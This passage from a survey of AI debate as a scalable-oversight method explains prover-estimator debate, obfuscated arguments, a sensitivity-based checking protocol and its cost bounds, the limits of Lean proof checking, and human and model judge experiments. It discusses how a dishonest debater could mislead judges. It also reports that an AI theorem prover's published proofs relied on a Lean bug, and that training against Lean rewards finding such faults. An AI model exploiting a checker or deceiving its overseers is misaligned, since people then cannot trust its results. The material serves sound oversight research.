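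Both conditions are necessary. Irving points out that, without the second, one could rewrite any problem as a polynomial, as in the protocol of Chen and colleagues. This would supply plenty of independent evidence, but Alice could not work out the answers.

Soundness does not require stability. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who keeps her average reward below the fixed amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. If the fixed amount is 1 point and Alice answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, she earns at most 0.8 + η on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. If Alice has no stable arguments, she doesn't receive the reward, but lying still doesn't earn her one.

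Together, the two results describe where training should end up. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. When Alice commits first, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium and every close enough approximation to one. The term ε is a small tolerance in the theorem's conditions, which limit how far training may fall short of the equilibrium and how often Alice may lack a suitable split. If ε is 1 per cent, she answers correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

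Developers could also use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked, because without stable arguments her reward falls below a known threshold. But this check works only if Bob's training has kept pace with Alice's, since a badly trained Bob would let a lying Alice earn a high reward too.

### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

In the example with 1,000 parts, it was obvious what Bob should say. In general, Alice may have partial knowledge of where the errors are. For example, she may suspect that claims about memory use are false more often than claims about sorting, and bet accordingly.

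A weather forecaster faces a similar problem. Suppose a gambler has the same instruments as the forecaster and can bet against any forecast. If it rains more often than forecast when the wind is easterly, the gambler can profit. But if the gambler can't detect any pattern in the forecast errors, no betting strategy makes money on average. This can be true even when the forecasts are far from certain, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain, as long as nobody with those instruments can do better.

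Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if no test Alice could run can distinguish, on average, a correct set of answers from a set drawn from his probabilities. Each of her bets is such a test, so she then gains almost nothing by betting.

The proof constructs such a Bob, who starts by treating all 2^*q* combinations of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. If one of Alice's tests can distinguish his estimates from the truth by more than a small amount, he adjusts them in the direction the test indicates, and he continues until no test can do so. This is a form of online gradient descent, so a standard result limits the number of adjustments, however hard the sub-claims are. The finished Bob only has to repeat the adjustments, each of which uses a computation Alice could do herself.

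Nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The procedure proves that a Bob of limited size exists. Training would have to find him some other way, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The bound on Bob's size is

O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²),

where *n* is the length of the question. The exponential factor arises because Bob needs a probability for every combination of answers, and each additional sub-claim multiplies it by eight. For three sub-claims the factor 2^(3*q*) is 512, for ten it is about a billion, and for 99 it is about 10⁸⁹. A majority vote over 99 papers may therefore be very stable, but the theorem gives no feasible Bob for it if Alice lists all 99 in one split. Bob may not need all this in practice. A person judging 99 papers would probably notice that some come from the same laboratory and ignore most other combinations,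 but the proof doesn't rely on shortcuts like this.

The margin η must also be much smaller than the opening reward, or Alice could make up for a wrong answer with small gains from her bets. With ρ = 4 and the last stake fixed at 1, each additional level divides the opening reward by four. Keeping η in proportion then multiplies 1/η² by sixteen.

### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used marginal ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the corrected paper's last three authors, found and fixed the error.

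The marginal probability that a sub-claim is false is its overall chance of being false. The conditional probability is its chance of being false given how the other sub-claims turned out. In the example with 1,000 parts, each part has a marginal probability of 1/1,000 of being false. But if the first 999 are true, the last must be false, so its conditional probability is 1.

The old definition considered only cases in which each sub-claim had a small chance of being wrong, regardless of what had happened to the earlier ones. This leaves out errors that tend to occur together, which Bob is free to include in his estimates.

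Suppose a conclusion rests on three pieces of evidence, at least two of which must hold, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose errors occur only in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs occurs 5 per cent of the time. Each piece is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the conclusion is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Under the old definition, errors in this argument shrink between the evidence and the conclusion, but the new definition gives ρ = 1.5, so they can grow.

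The old theorem required errors to shrink at every split. In the original post, Brown-Cohen and Irving describe an argument in which 90 per cent confidence in each sub-claim should give about 95 per cent confidence in the main claim. No argument can guarantee this under the new definition, because any set of errors that overturns the conclusion might always occur together, making the conclusion wrong as often as those errors occur. So ρ is always at least 1, and the remaining question is how fast errors can grow.

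The rewards changed as a result. In the earlier version, the stakes grew at each level by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)), where ρ was below 1 and ε was the size of the errors that the argument had to withstand. With ε at 10 per cent and ρ at one half, the factor is 80. The corrected version multiplies the stakes by ρ instead. The guaranteed accuracy fell from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε, and the exponential factor in the computation Bob needs rose from 2^(2*q*) to 2^(3*q*).

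The correction also weakens one reason to think that stable arguments are common. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had proved that an argument can always be made stable if every judgement at the bottom has enough independent evidence. They take majority votes over the evidence, as John von Neumann did to build reliable circuits from unreliable components. Majority votes don't lower ρ under the corrected definition. If ten claims must all hold, ρ is 10. If each claim is decided by a majority of 101 pieces of evidence, 51 errors about a single claim overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 10 × 101/51, or about 20. The extra evidence helps only if its errors are independent, which the corrected definition doesn't assume.

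### True arguments that get no reward

Some true claims have no stable argument. Suppose Alice correctly says that 1,000 parts all hold, in a protocol set up for ρ = 4. Bob can give the same estimates he gave for the obfuscated argument: a zero probability that the whole claim is true and a 99.9 per cent probability that each part is. Alice gets nothing from the opening reward, and nothing from the first bet because Bob's estimates are consistent. When the judge confirms the part she picks, she gains 4 × 0.001, or 0.004 points, whereas an honest prover with a stable argument would have earned one point.

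In principle, the protocol could accommodate this argument by multiplying the stakes by 1,000 at each level. Alice would get her full point, but the stake on the judge's bet would be 1,000 times the opening reward.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. They also think people should distrust any argument that relies on many imprecise judgements all being right. Scientists who combine the results of many studies already do a similar check by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

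That is reasonable for a review of the evidence on caffeine and learning, but less so for a mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, where one false step can ruin the result and careful authors can still get every step right. The same is true of a program with 1,000 necessary functions. If the whole argument for such a claim is short enough, Alice can still write it out, as in the doubly-efficient debates.

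### Guarantees that hold only on average

Even when the theorem applies, a judge can't use it to determine which debater is right about a particular question. Alice's reward in one debate is partly random, and soundness limits only her average reward over many questions. If the guarantee allows 5 per cent of her answers to be wrong, those errors could all be in one difficult subject. The protocol is therefore a way to train honest systems. It provides no separate guarantee for a user deciding whether to accept a particular pull request.

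Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, because the proof fixes hers first and then constructs his in response. If she learns to recognise a pattern she used to miss, she may be able to exploit estimates that were safe before, and Bob has to adjust again. Li and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the corrected paper, say that Bob's winning reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. They think training is much more stable when honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Their protocol has this property, and its guarantee holds for each question separately.

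The judge's errors also remain a problem. One reader of the 2025 post imagined a judge who finds claims with a negative tone less likely to be true. If Alice picks such claims, Bob's estimates may become inconsistent if he predicts the judge's biased answers, and he loses the last bet if he doesn't. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and was particularly concerned about using these methods to evaluate safety research, since people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

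### Does this change the outlook for obfuscated arguments?

Beth Barnes, whose experiments had revealed the problem, was impressed by the technical work. But she commented on the original post that the work should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. She also found the title, "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading. The corrected paper keeps the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

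Jacob Pfau asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every suspicious argument. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

Barnes thinks the problem might rarely occur in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most of what debaters know has a short, stable argument. She allows that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thinks there are clear exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations.

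Alternatively, a protocol might distinguish debaters who could quickly tell which branch contains a flaw from those who could not. A mathematician can often see that a proposed lemma is false without checking its proof, so a long proof may be trustworthy even if every step matters. When the argument is unstable, prover-estimator debate does not use this ability and treats an expert's proof with 1,000 necessary steps much like 1,000 guesses.

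Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. The post had already said that the paper offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The corrected definition clarifies what a stable argument must look like but doesn't show that such arguments are common.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with the protocol, with people or language models. Brown-Cohen and Irving suspect that the exact rules may be too restrictive for a working training method. They suggest keeping the main features: Alice chooses where to continue, Bob expresses only reasonable uncertainty, and Alice earns rewards by predicting the direction of his inconsistencies.

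Irving also said that most experiments on scalable oversight since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped for better datasets and more trials with people. Barnes would prefer a few well-trained judges who study each debate closely and must get the answer right almost every time. She thinks researchers looking for a small improvement over a baseline need so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

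Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters who have read a textbook argue about whether it uses a particular theorem to prove another, and the judge can't see the book. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't tell who is right by checking the logic. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence of that.

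## How much does checking cost when small errors can reverse a conclusion?

Prover-estimator debate needs a Bob who can produce well-judged probabilities, and nobody has shown that training would produce one. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems. Their Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and he makes no estimates.

At the start of each round, Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and says whether each one is true. She loses at once if the aggregator's output on these answers contradicts what she said about the current claim. Otherwise, Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, and Alice loses if the result is above an agreed limit ρ. If it isn't, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the next round is about that sub-claim.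 After *d* rounds, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

In the earlier example, a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any of them, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of choosing a false sub-claim.

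### Sensitivity as a linear program

A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them at once would change the conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive block.

To define fractional block sensitivity, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B of zero or more. For every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

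maximise Σ_B *w*_B, subject to Σ_{B∋i} *w*_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim *i*.

A large total means that there are many ways to overturn the conclusion and that they hardly overlap, so the errors could be in many different places. If we counted only groups that share no papers, the 66 papers would give three groups of 17, with 15 papers left over. Fractional weights let us use the leftover papers too, and giving every possible group of 17 the same weight brings the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

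This is a linear program, and it has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights *t*ᵢ on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈B} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing and the second as hitting. In the first, we pack in as much block weight as possible, and in the second, we spread as little weight as possible over the elements while giving every block a total weight of at least 1.

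Bob can divide each *t*ᵢ by their total to get the probabilities for his random pick. To show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, he can list some blocks with permitted weights that add up to more than ρ, and anyone can check the addition.

In an appendix to the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this quantity is the same as the stability bound ρ. Dividing the block weights by their total turns them into probabilities that certain errors occur together, which stability limits.

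### Three arguments with 99 parts

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 must hold, and 66 do | 17 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Most of 99 must hold, and 50 do | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 must hold, and they do | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

In the first row, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the weights of any 17 papers add up to 1. In the second row, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. The other 49 papers get no weight, because an error about one of them would only help Alice's case. In the third row, all 99 sub-claims need a weight of 1.

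The result depends on Alice's answers as well as on the aggregator. Suppose a claim is true only if all 99 parts hold, and Alice says that it is *false* because part 40 fails and the others hold. Her answer about part 40 is the only one whose reversal would change the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob always picks part 40. Under this rule, refuting a claim with a counterexample requires the least possible checking, while defending it requires much more.

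The weights can also differ between sub-claims. Suppose the conclusion requires that at least 50 of 98 studies support it and that the shared dataset is genuine. Alice says that 66 studies support it and that the dataset is genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each supporting study gets 1/17, for a total of 4.9. Bob therefore asks about the dataset about 20 per cent of the time and about any given supporting study 1.2 per cent of the time. If he picked evenly among all 99 sub-claims, he would ask about the dataset only 1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in the single-prover proofs described earlier corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

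Bob can check fewer papers by picking them at random, but he gives up certainty. To be sure that the majority exists, someone would have to confirm 50 supporting papers. In the first case, 11 random picks have more than a 95 per cent chance of including a false paper if Alice's conclusion is wrong. Complexity theorists call a set of answers like the 50 confirmations a certificate. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) uses a randomised version, which counts the queries a verifier needs on average if it can choose them at random.

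Under a fixed limit, a difference of one paper can also decide whether an argument passes. With ρ set at 4, an argument from 66 papers passes, but an argument from 65 has a sensitivity of 65/16, or 4.06, so Alice loses even if she reports all 65 papers correctly.

### Why a false claim is caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she passes both of the tests at the start of the round. Let *B* be the set of sub-claims she has answered incorrectly. *B* can't be empty, because the aggregator would turn a full set of correct answers into the correct conclusion, and she would have failed the first test. Reversing her answers on *B* would make all her answers correct and change the conclusion. So *B* is a sensitive block, even if neither debater knows which sub-claims are in it.

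The dual weights on every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The probability that Bob picks a sub-claim from *B* is therefore

Σ_{i∈B} *t*ᵢ / Σᵢ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice starts the next round defending another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. The probability that she fails a test along the way or reaches the judge with a wrong answer is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

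If an honest Alice can find a tree in which every split stays within the limit, and can answer every sub-claim correctly, she wins every run whatever Bob picks. A single loss is then enough to reject a claim. Bob can depart from his probabilities without harming her. If he knows which sub-claim is false, he can go straight to it, but the theorem doesn't rely on him knowing.

The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument whose sensitivity exceeds a limit. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. Her argument has a sensitivity of 1,000, so with a limit of 4 she loses immediately, and Bob doesn't have to look for the factor.

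### What three levels cost, and what ten cost

The table compares the number of leaves in a tree of width 99 with ρᵈ, the average number of runs needed to catch a false claim in the worst case.

| | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All leaves (99ᵈ) | 970,299 | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Every split rests on 50 of 99 | 125,000 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Every split rests on 66 of 99 | 59 | 778,000 |

If all 99 parts must hold at every split, ρᵈ equals the number of leaves, and the protocol saves nothing.

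For a two-thirds majority, a tree with three levels and nearly a million leaves needs 174 runs to give a 95 per cent chance of catching a false claim. If each run ends in a question that takes a person ten minutes, that is 29 hours of work, far less than checking every leaf. Ten levels need 2.3 million runs, or close to 190 working years. The number of runs grows a little more slowly than the cube root of the number of leaves, but that is still too fast for deep trees to be practical.

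Wide, shallow trees take less work to check than narrow, deep ones. A tree of width 10 and depth 6 has about as many leaves as one of width 99 and depth 3. Suppose at least six of the ten parts must hold at each split, and Alice says that eight do. Three errors would reverse the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 8/3. Multiplying this over six levels gives about 360, which is about six times the work for the wider tree, even though each split in the narrow tree has stronger support.

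Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, an assumption that matters more when the debate is run repeatedly. Suppose a person wrongly contradicts an honest Alice once in 1,000 questions. Over 174 runs, she would have a 16 per cent chance of losing at least once. At depth 3, the judge could allow for this by counting losses, since a false claim loses at least 1.7 per cent of runs and a true one about 0.1 per cent. At depth 10, the theorem guarantees only that a false claim loses one run in 778,000, which is too rare to detect when mistakes alone cause about one loss in 1,000. Asking several people each question helps if their errors are independent.

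Training would need repeated runs too. At depth 3, a lying Alice can win up to 98.3 per cent of single runs, so honesty raises her score very little. If no argument for the truth fits within the limit, lying even scores higher than honesty. She loses every run if she argues for the truth from 50 papers, but she can invent 66 papers' worth of support for a falsehood and win most of the time. Developers could prevent this by treating 174 runs as one debate, which Alice wins only if she wins every run.

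### Guarantees for each question

The new protocol improves most on prover-estimator debate for users who have to judge one particular claim. Its guarantee is worst-case, so it applies to each question and not just on average. After training, a user could run the protocol on one research paper and rely on the result, if the paper's main claim has a suitable tree.

If Alice has such a tree, honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it's the best choice whatever the other one does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to keep adapting to Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving him several training updates for each one of hers. In the new protocol, Bob's best strategy is a fixed calculation, so an ordinary computer program could play Bob if the aggregator is a simple rule.

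The calculation can still be large, because the dual has one condition for every sensitive block and 99 sub-claims can have up to 2⁹⁹ − 1 sensitive blocks. For a majority vote, symmetry reduces the calculation to one line, and for "all must hold" only the 99 single sub-claims matter. An irregular rule with many parts could be much harder. But in the general theorem for prover-estimator debate, Bob's work grows exponentially with the width even when the rule is simple.

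There is some evidence that the weaker kind of guarantee causes trouble in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate, with long texts and questions that had verifiable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory, but the training results still differed from the protocol's guarantees. This doesn't show that the new protocol would train better. Li and colleagues report no experiments, and the small difference in reward between honest and dishonest single runs could cause its own problems.

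### Can any protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is through questions to an oracle. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree and can communicate with Alice without limit. The theorem limits only *m*, the number of questions the checker may ask the human-judgement oracle.

If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ for a given set of leaf answers, then, by the theorem, changing some of those answers can reverse the conclusion at the top while shifting the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most *m*/ρᵈ, where *m* is the number of questions it asks. To be right 95 per cent of the time in both situations, the checker must accept at least 95 per cent of the time in one and at most 5 per cent in the other. That is a difference of at least 90 percentage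 points, so it must ask at least 0.9ρᵈ questions. With a two-thirds majority at each split, this minimum is 53 questions at depth 3 and about 700,000 at depth 10. The protocol needs 174 and 2.3 million for the same accuracy, which is at most about 3.3 times as many as the best possible protocol would need.

The proof places the errors where the checker seldom looks. With the 66 papers, an average group of 17 gets 17/66 of the checker's questions, so at least one group gets no more than that, and the errors go there. Each of those 17 papers has its own tree of evidence beneath it, which contains another neglected group by the same argument. The checker's chance of looking in the right place shrinks by a factor of ρ at every level.

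The theorem assumes that every leaf is a different question. If all 99 leaves depended on whether the same dataset was genuine, one answer would settle them all. Real arguments often reuse evidence, so they may need less checking than the formula suggests, as long as somebody notices the overlap. The theorem also applies only to a fixed tree. If Alice can find another argument for the same claim with fewer levels or less sensitive splits, only that argument needs to be checked.

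The other assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so that one answer reveals nothing about the next. This matters because when answers follow a low-degree polynomial, as described earlier, a judge can check a whole list of them with one query. Human answers don't follow a polynomial, but they are related. A person who thinks one study's sample was too small will probably say the same about a similar study. Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, since this one uses none of his knowledge of the subject.

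### Finding an error and pointing to it

These large numbers are consistent with the result that a judge has to read only about log *n* bits to decide a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that result for debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob already knows where the error is and only has to tell the judge. In a tree with 99¹⁰ leaves, he can name any leaf in 67 bits.

The lower bound of Li and colleagues applies to the number of questions needed to *find* that leaf, whether Bob or the judge asks them. At depth 10, Bob needs hundreds of thousands of answers to get 67 useful bits to pass on. A full written record doesn't avoid this problem. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's part to a single question here, but the debaters would have to work through all *q*ᵈ leaves.

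How much of this work falls on people depends on how well Bob can predict the judge. If he predicts well, he can explore the branches privately and call on a person only when he expects the judge to contradict Alice. He would also need a saved copy of Alice, as in cross-examination, so that she can't change her answers when he returns to a branch. The 190 working years would then become computing time. But Bob's prediction would have to be right at the leaf that matters, which may be an unusual question he has had little practice on.

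### Proofs in which every step must hold

A mathematical proof with 1,024 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,024 if Alice presents it in one split. If she keeps halving it instead, there are ten levels, each with a sensitivity of 2. These multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the amount of checking is the same. However she divides the proof, random picks are no better than checking steps at random.

A short proof is no problem, since a judge can read all of it. Commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes said that an argument needs a combination of stability and compactness, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. In her view, the important quantity is how fast a judge exploring the tree gathers evidence about which debater is dishonest. The new protocol gives a lower bound on that rate, because each run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least ρ⁻ᵈ.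 A 20-step proof does better by this measure than ten levels of two-thirds majorities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing human checking of long proofs with machine checking. They hope that relevant problems fall into two groups. Some, like proofs, depend precisely on every part, and others, like most empirical science, rest on a body of noisy evidence. Debaters could write machine-checkable proofs in Lean for all the mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They call this hope optimistic, and nobody has shown that real problems divide this way.

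In Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean's elaborator runs automated proof methods and fills in missing details, and its kernel checks the finished proof. The kernel can check every one of a million steps because the rules for a valid step are explicit and each check takes little computer time. The lower bound doesn't apply, since no person has to judge whether a step is valid.

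Lean could greatly reduce the work of debating some arguments that are only partly mathematical. Suppose a conclusion needs all 99 of its sub-claims, of which 95 are mathematical and four are about the quality of some data. If Lean has verified the 95, only errors in the other four can reverse the conclusion. Bob picks one of those four, and the sensitivity falls from 99 to 4.

But Lean has verified 95 formal statements, and each must mean the same as the sub-claim it stands for. If a person has to judge this 95 times, and every answer matters, the sensitivity returns to 99. Alice can avoid most of these judgements by combining the mathematics into one theorem. Lean then checks that the intermediate results fit together, and a person only has to compare the final statement, including its definitions, with what Alice claims in words. That leaves one question about the translation and four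 about the data, so the sensitivity is 5.

### What a person still has to check

Comparing a formal statement with the written one can be hard. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) started a discussion among Lean users about when to trust a proof from an outsider or an AI system. In one reply, Timothy Chow distinguishes famous conjectures, whose formal versions many people can examine once and everyone can use afterwards, from ordinary lemmas in preprints. He thinks the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the written one, even if the author is cooperative. Most sub-claims in a debate are like these lemmas, because Alice makes them up as she goes, and she may not be cooperative.

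A formal statement can also be vacuously true. If its assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, argue that the published success rates of AI theorem provers mix up three things: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether the problem is vacuous. Among other checks, their audit searches for counterexamples and scores how well the formal statement fits the original. This score can help a person decide which statements to read closely, but it is another estimate and doesn't prove that the two statements match.

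The author can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. An axiom may be reasonable if it stands for a known result that would take years to formalise. Rute says every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so a judge can see what Alice has assumed, and those assumptions can be debated like any other sub-claim.

Lean has had faults, and training an AI system against it rewards the system for finding more. Another participant in the discussion, Niels Voss, collected earlier cases. Some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI theorem prover, were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When an automated search for the next step failed, Lean could fill the gap with a placeholder without warning, though the list of axioms would have revealed it. In May 2025, Mario Carneiro found an error in the kernel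 itself, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

Newer tools, such as SafeVerify and Comparator, check a proof against a separate file that contains only the theorem's statement. This stops an author from quietly changing the theorem, and it can catch many tricks in the proof. In December 2025, Rute said the tools were in beta at best. Someone trustworthy must also write the statement, so Alice can't supply it herself unless a person or another system examines it first.

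The proof checker Lean has helped the theory of debate, within limits. In their acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank it for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of their proof. The error in their 2025 preprint, however, came from the definition of stability. Lean can reject a proof that doesn't follow from a definition, but people had to work out which definition would describe arguments that are safe to trust.

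Lean also can't check whether a theorem applies to a particular case. Suppose it verifies that a statistical method gives an unbiased estimate of a drug's effect if doctors assigned patients to treatments at random. Even if the proof and the formal statement are both correct, whether the doctors did assign patients at random still has to be settled in the debate, perhaps using hospital records and interviews.

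## How well do real judges decide debates?

Most theorems about debate define the judge's answer at a leaf, the last question in a debate, as correct. Real judges misread questions and trust confident speakers, so the guarantees only help if people, or the models that stand in for them, usually get that question right. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by running debates on questions whose answers they know and counting how often the judge reaches the right answer.

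### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used reading comprehension questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text then chose between the answers, and the arguments didn't help them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

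Longer debates with skilled debaters worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), researchers at New York University recruited 19 people, including 12 from the university's debating team. Two debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask questions and decided when to stop. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long and include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine.

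The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but may write twice as much per turn as a debater. Michael and colleagues ran both debate and consultancy with human judges, using either people or GPT-4 as the experts.

| Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
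| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Single adviser, human | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Single adviser, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The 10-point gap between human debate and a human adviser is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.04). Some questions were faulty, so the researchers estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5 per cent.

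The last column shows the judges' overconfidence, which accuracy does not measure. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right one, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. Before the deduction, a judge who gives the right answer 90 per cent scores about −0.15, and one who gives it 10 per cent scores about −3.3. In three of the four formats, the average judge scored worse than if they had said 50–50 and stopped at once. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time.

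Debate had an advantage only when the experts could lie well. Dishonest human advisers deceived judges in 40 per cent of sessions. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it did so (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right answer (74 per cent).

Michael and colleagues also examined the debates that judges got wrong. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after a single round. A stronger debater would fix many of these errors. With a single adviser, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get a lying adviser to reveal the key passage, and a stronger adviser would make that worse.

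In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern when language models were the experts. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. When judges had a single adviser, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and their accuracy fell, according to Recchia and colleagues' review of that work.

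These results come from a setting that suits debate. If the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, and the story has him order the pumps repaired in advance, the honest debater can quote that line. The software confirms that the quotation is genuine, which nearly settles the dispute. The judges saw only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, because the debaters found the relevant lines for them. In the pull request debate, by contrast, the judge may have all the code and still not understand it. In the 2019 physics experiments, the debaters' advantage over the judges was also better understanding rather than access to a hidden text, and the dishonest side found arguments that nobody could refute.

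### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later ran experiments without the hidden text, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that included images. Debate's advantage over a single adviser shrank, and without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

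*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps in this setting. One model writes a program or solves a grid puzzle and defends the result. A critic may agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decides whether the result is correct. The baseline is the same exchange without the critic. No model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, which removes a handicap that earlier studies imposed on the single adviser.

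The table shows how often each model solves the tasks alone and how much the critic improves the judge's score. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters (tasks solved) | Judge (tasks solved) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
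| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The debaters were better than the judge at solving the tasks in all five pairs, so that alone can't explain why only three succeeded. In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less on its own once the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs also include the most capable models.

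Where the critic helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique. This is stronger evidence for AI critics than for the long debates in the theorems, because these judges could already see the whole task and the exchange didn't have to narrow a huge argument down to one small part.

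### Judges who start out wrong

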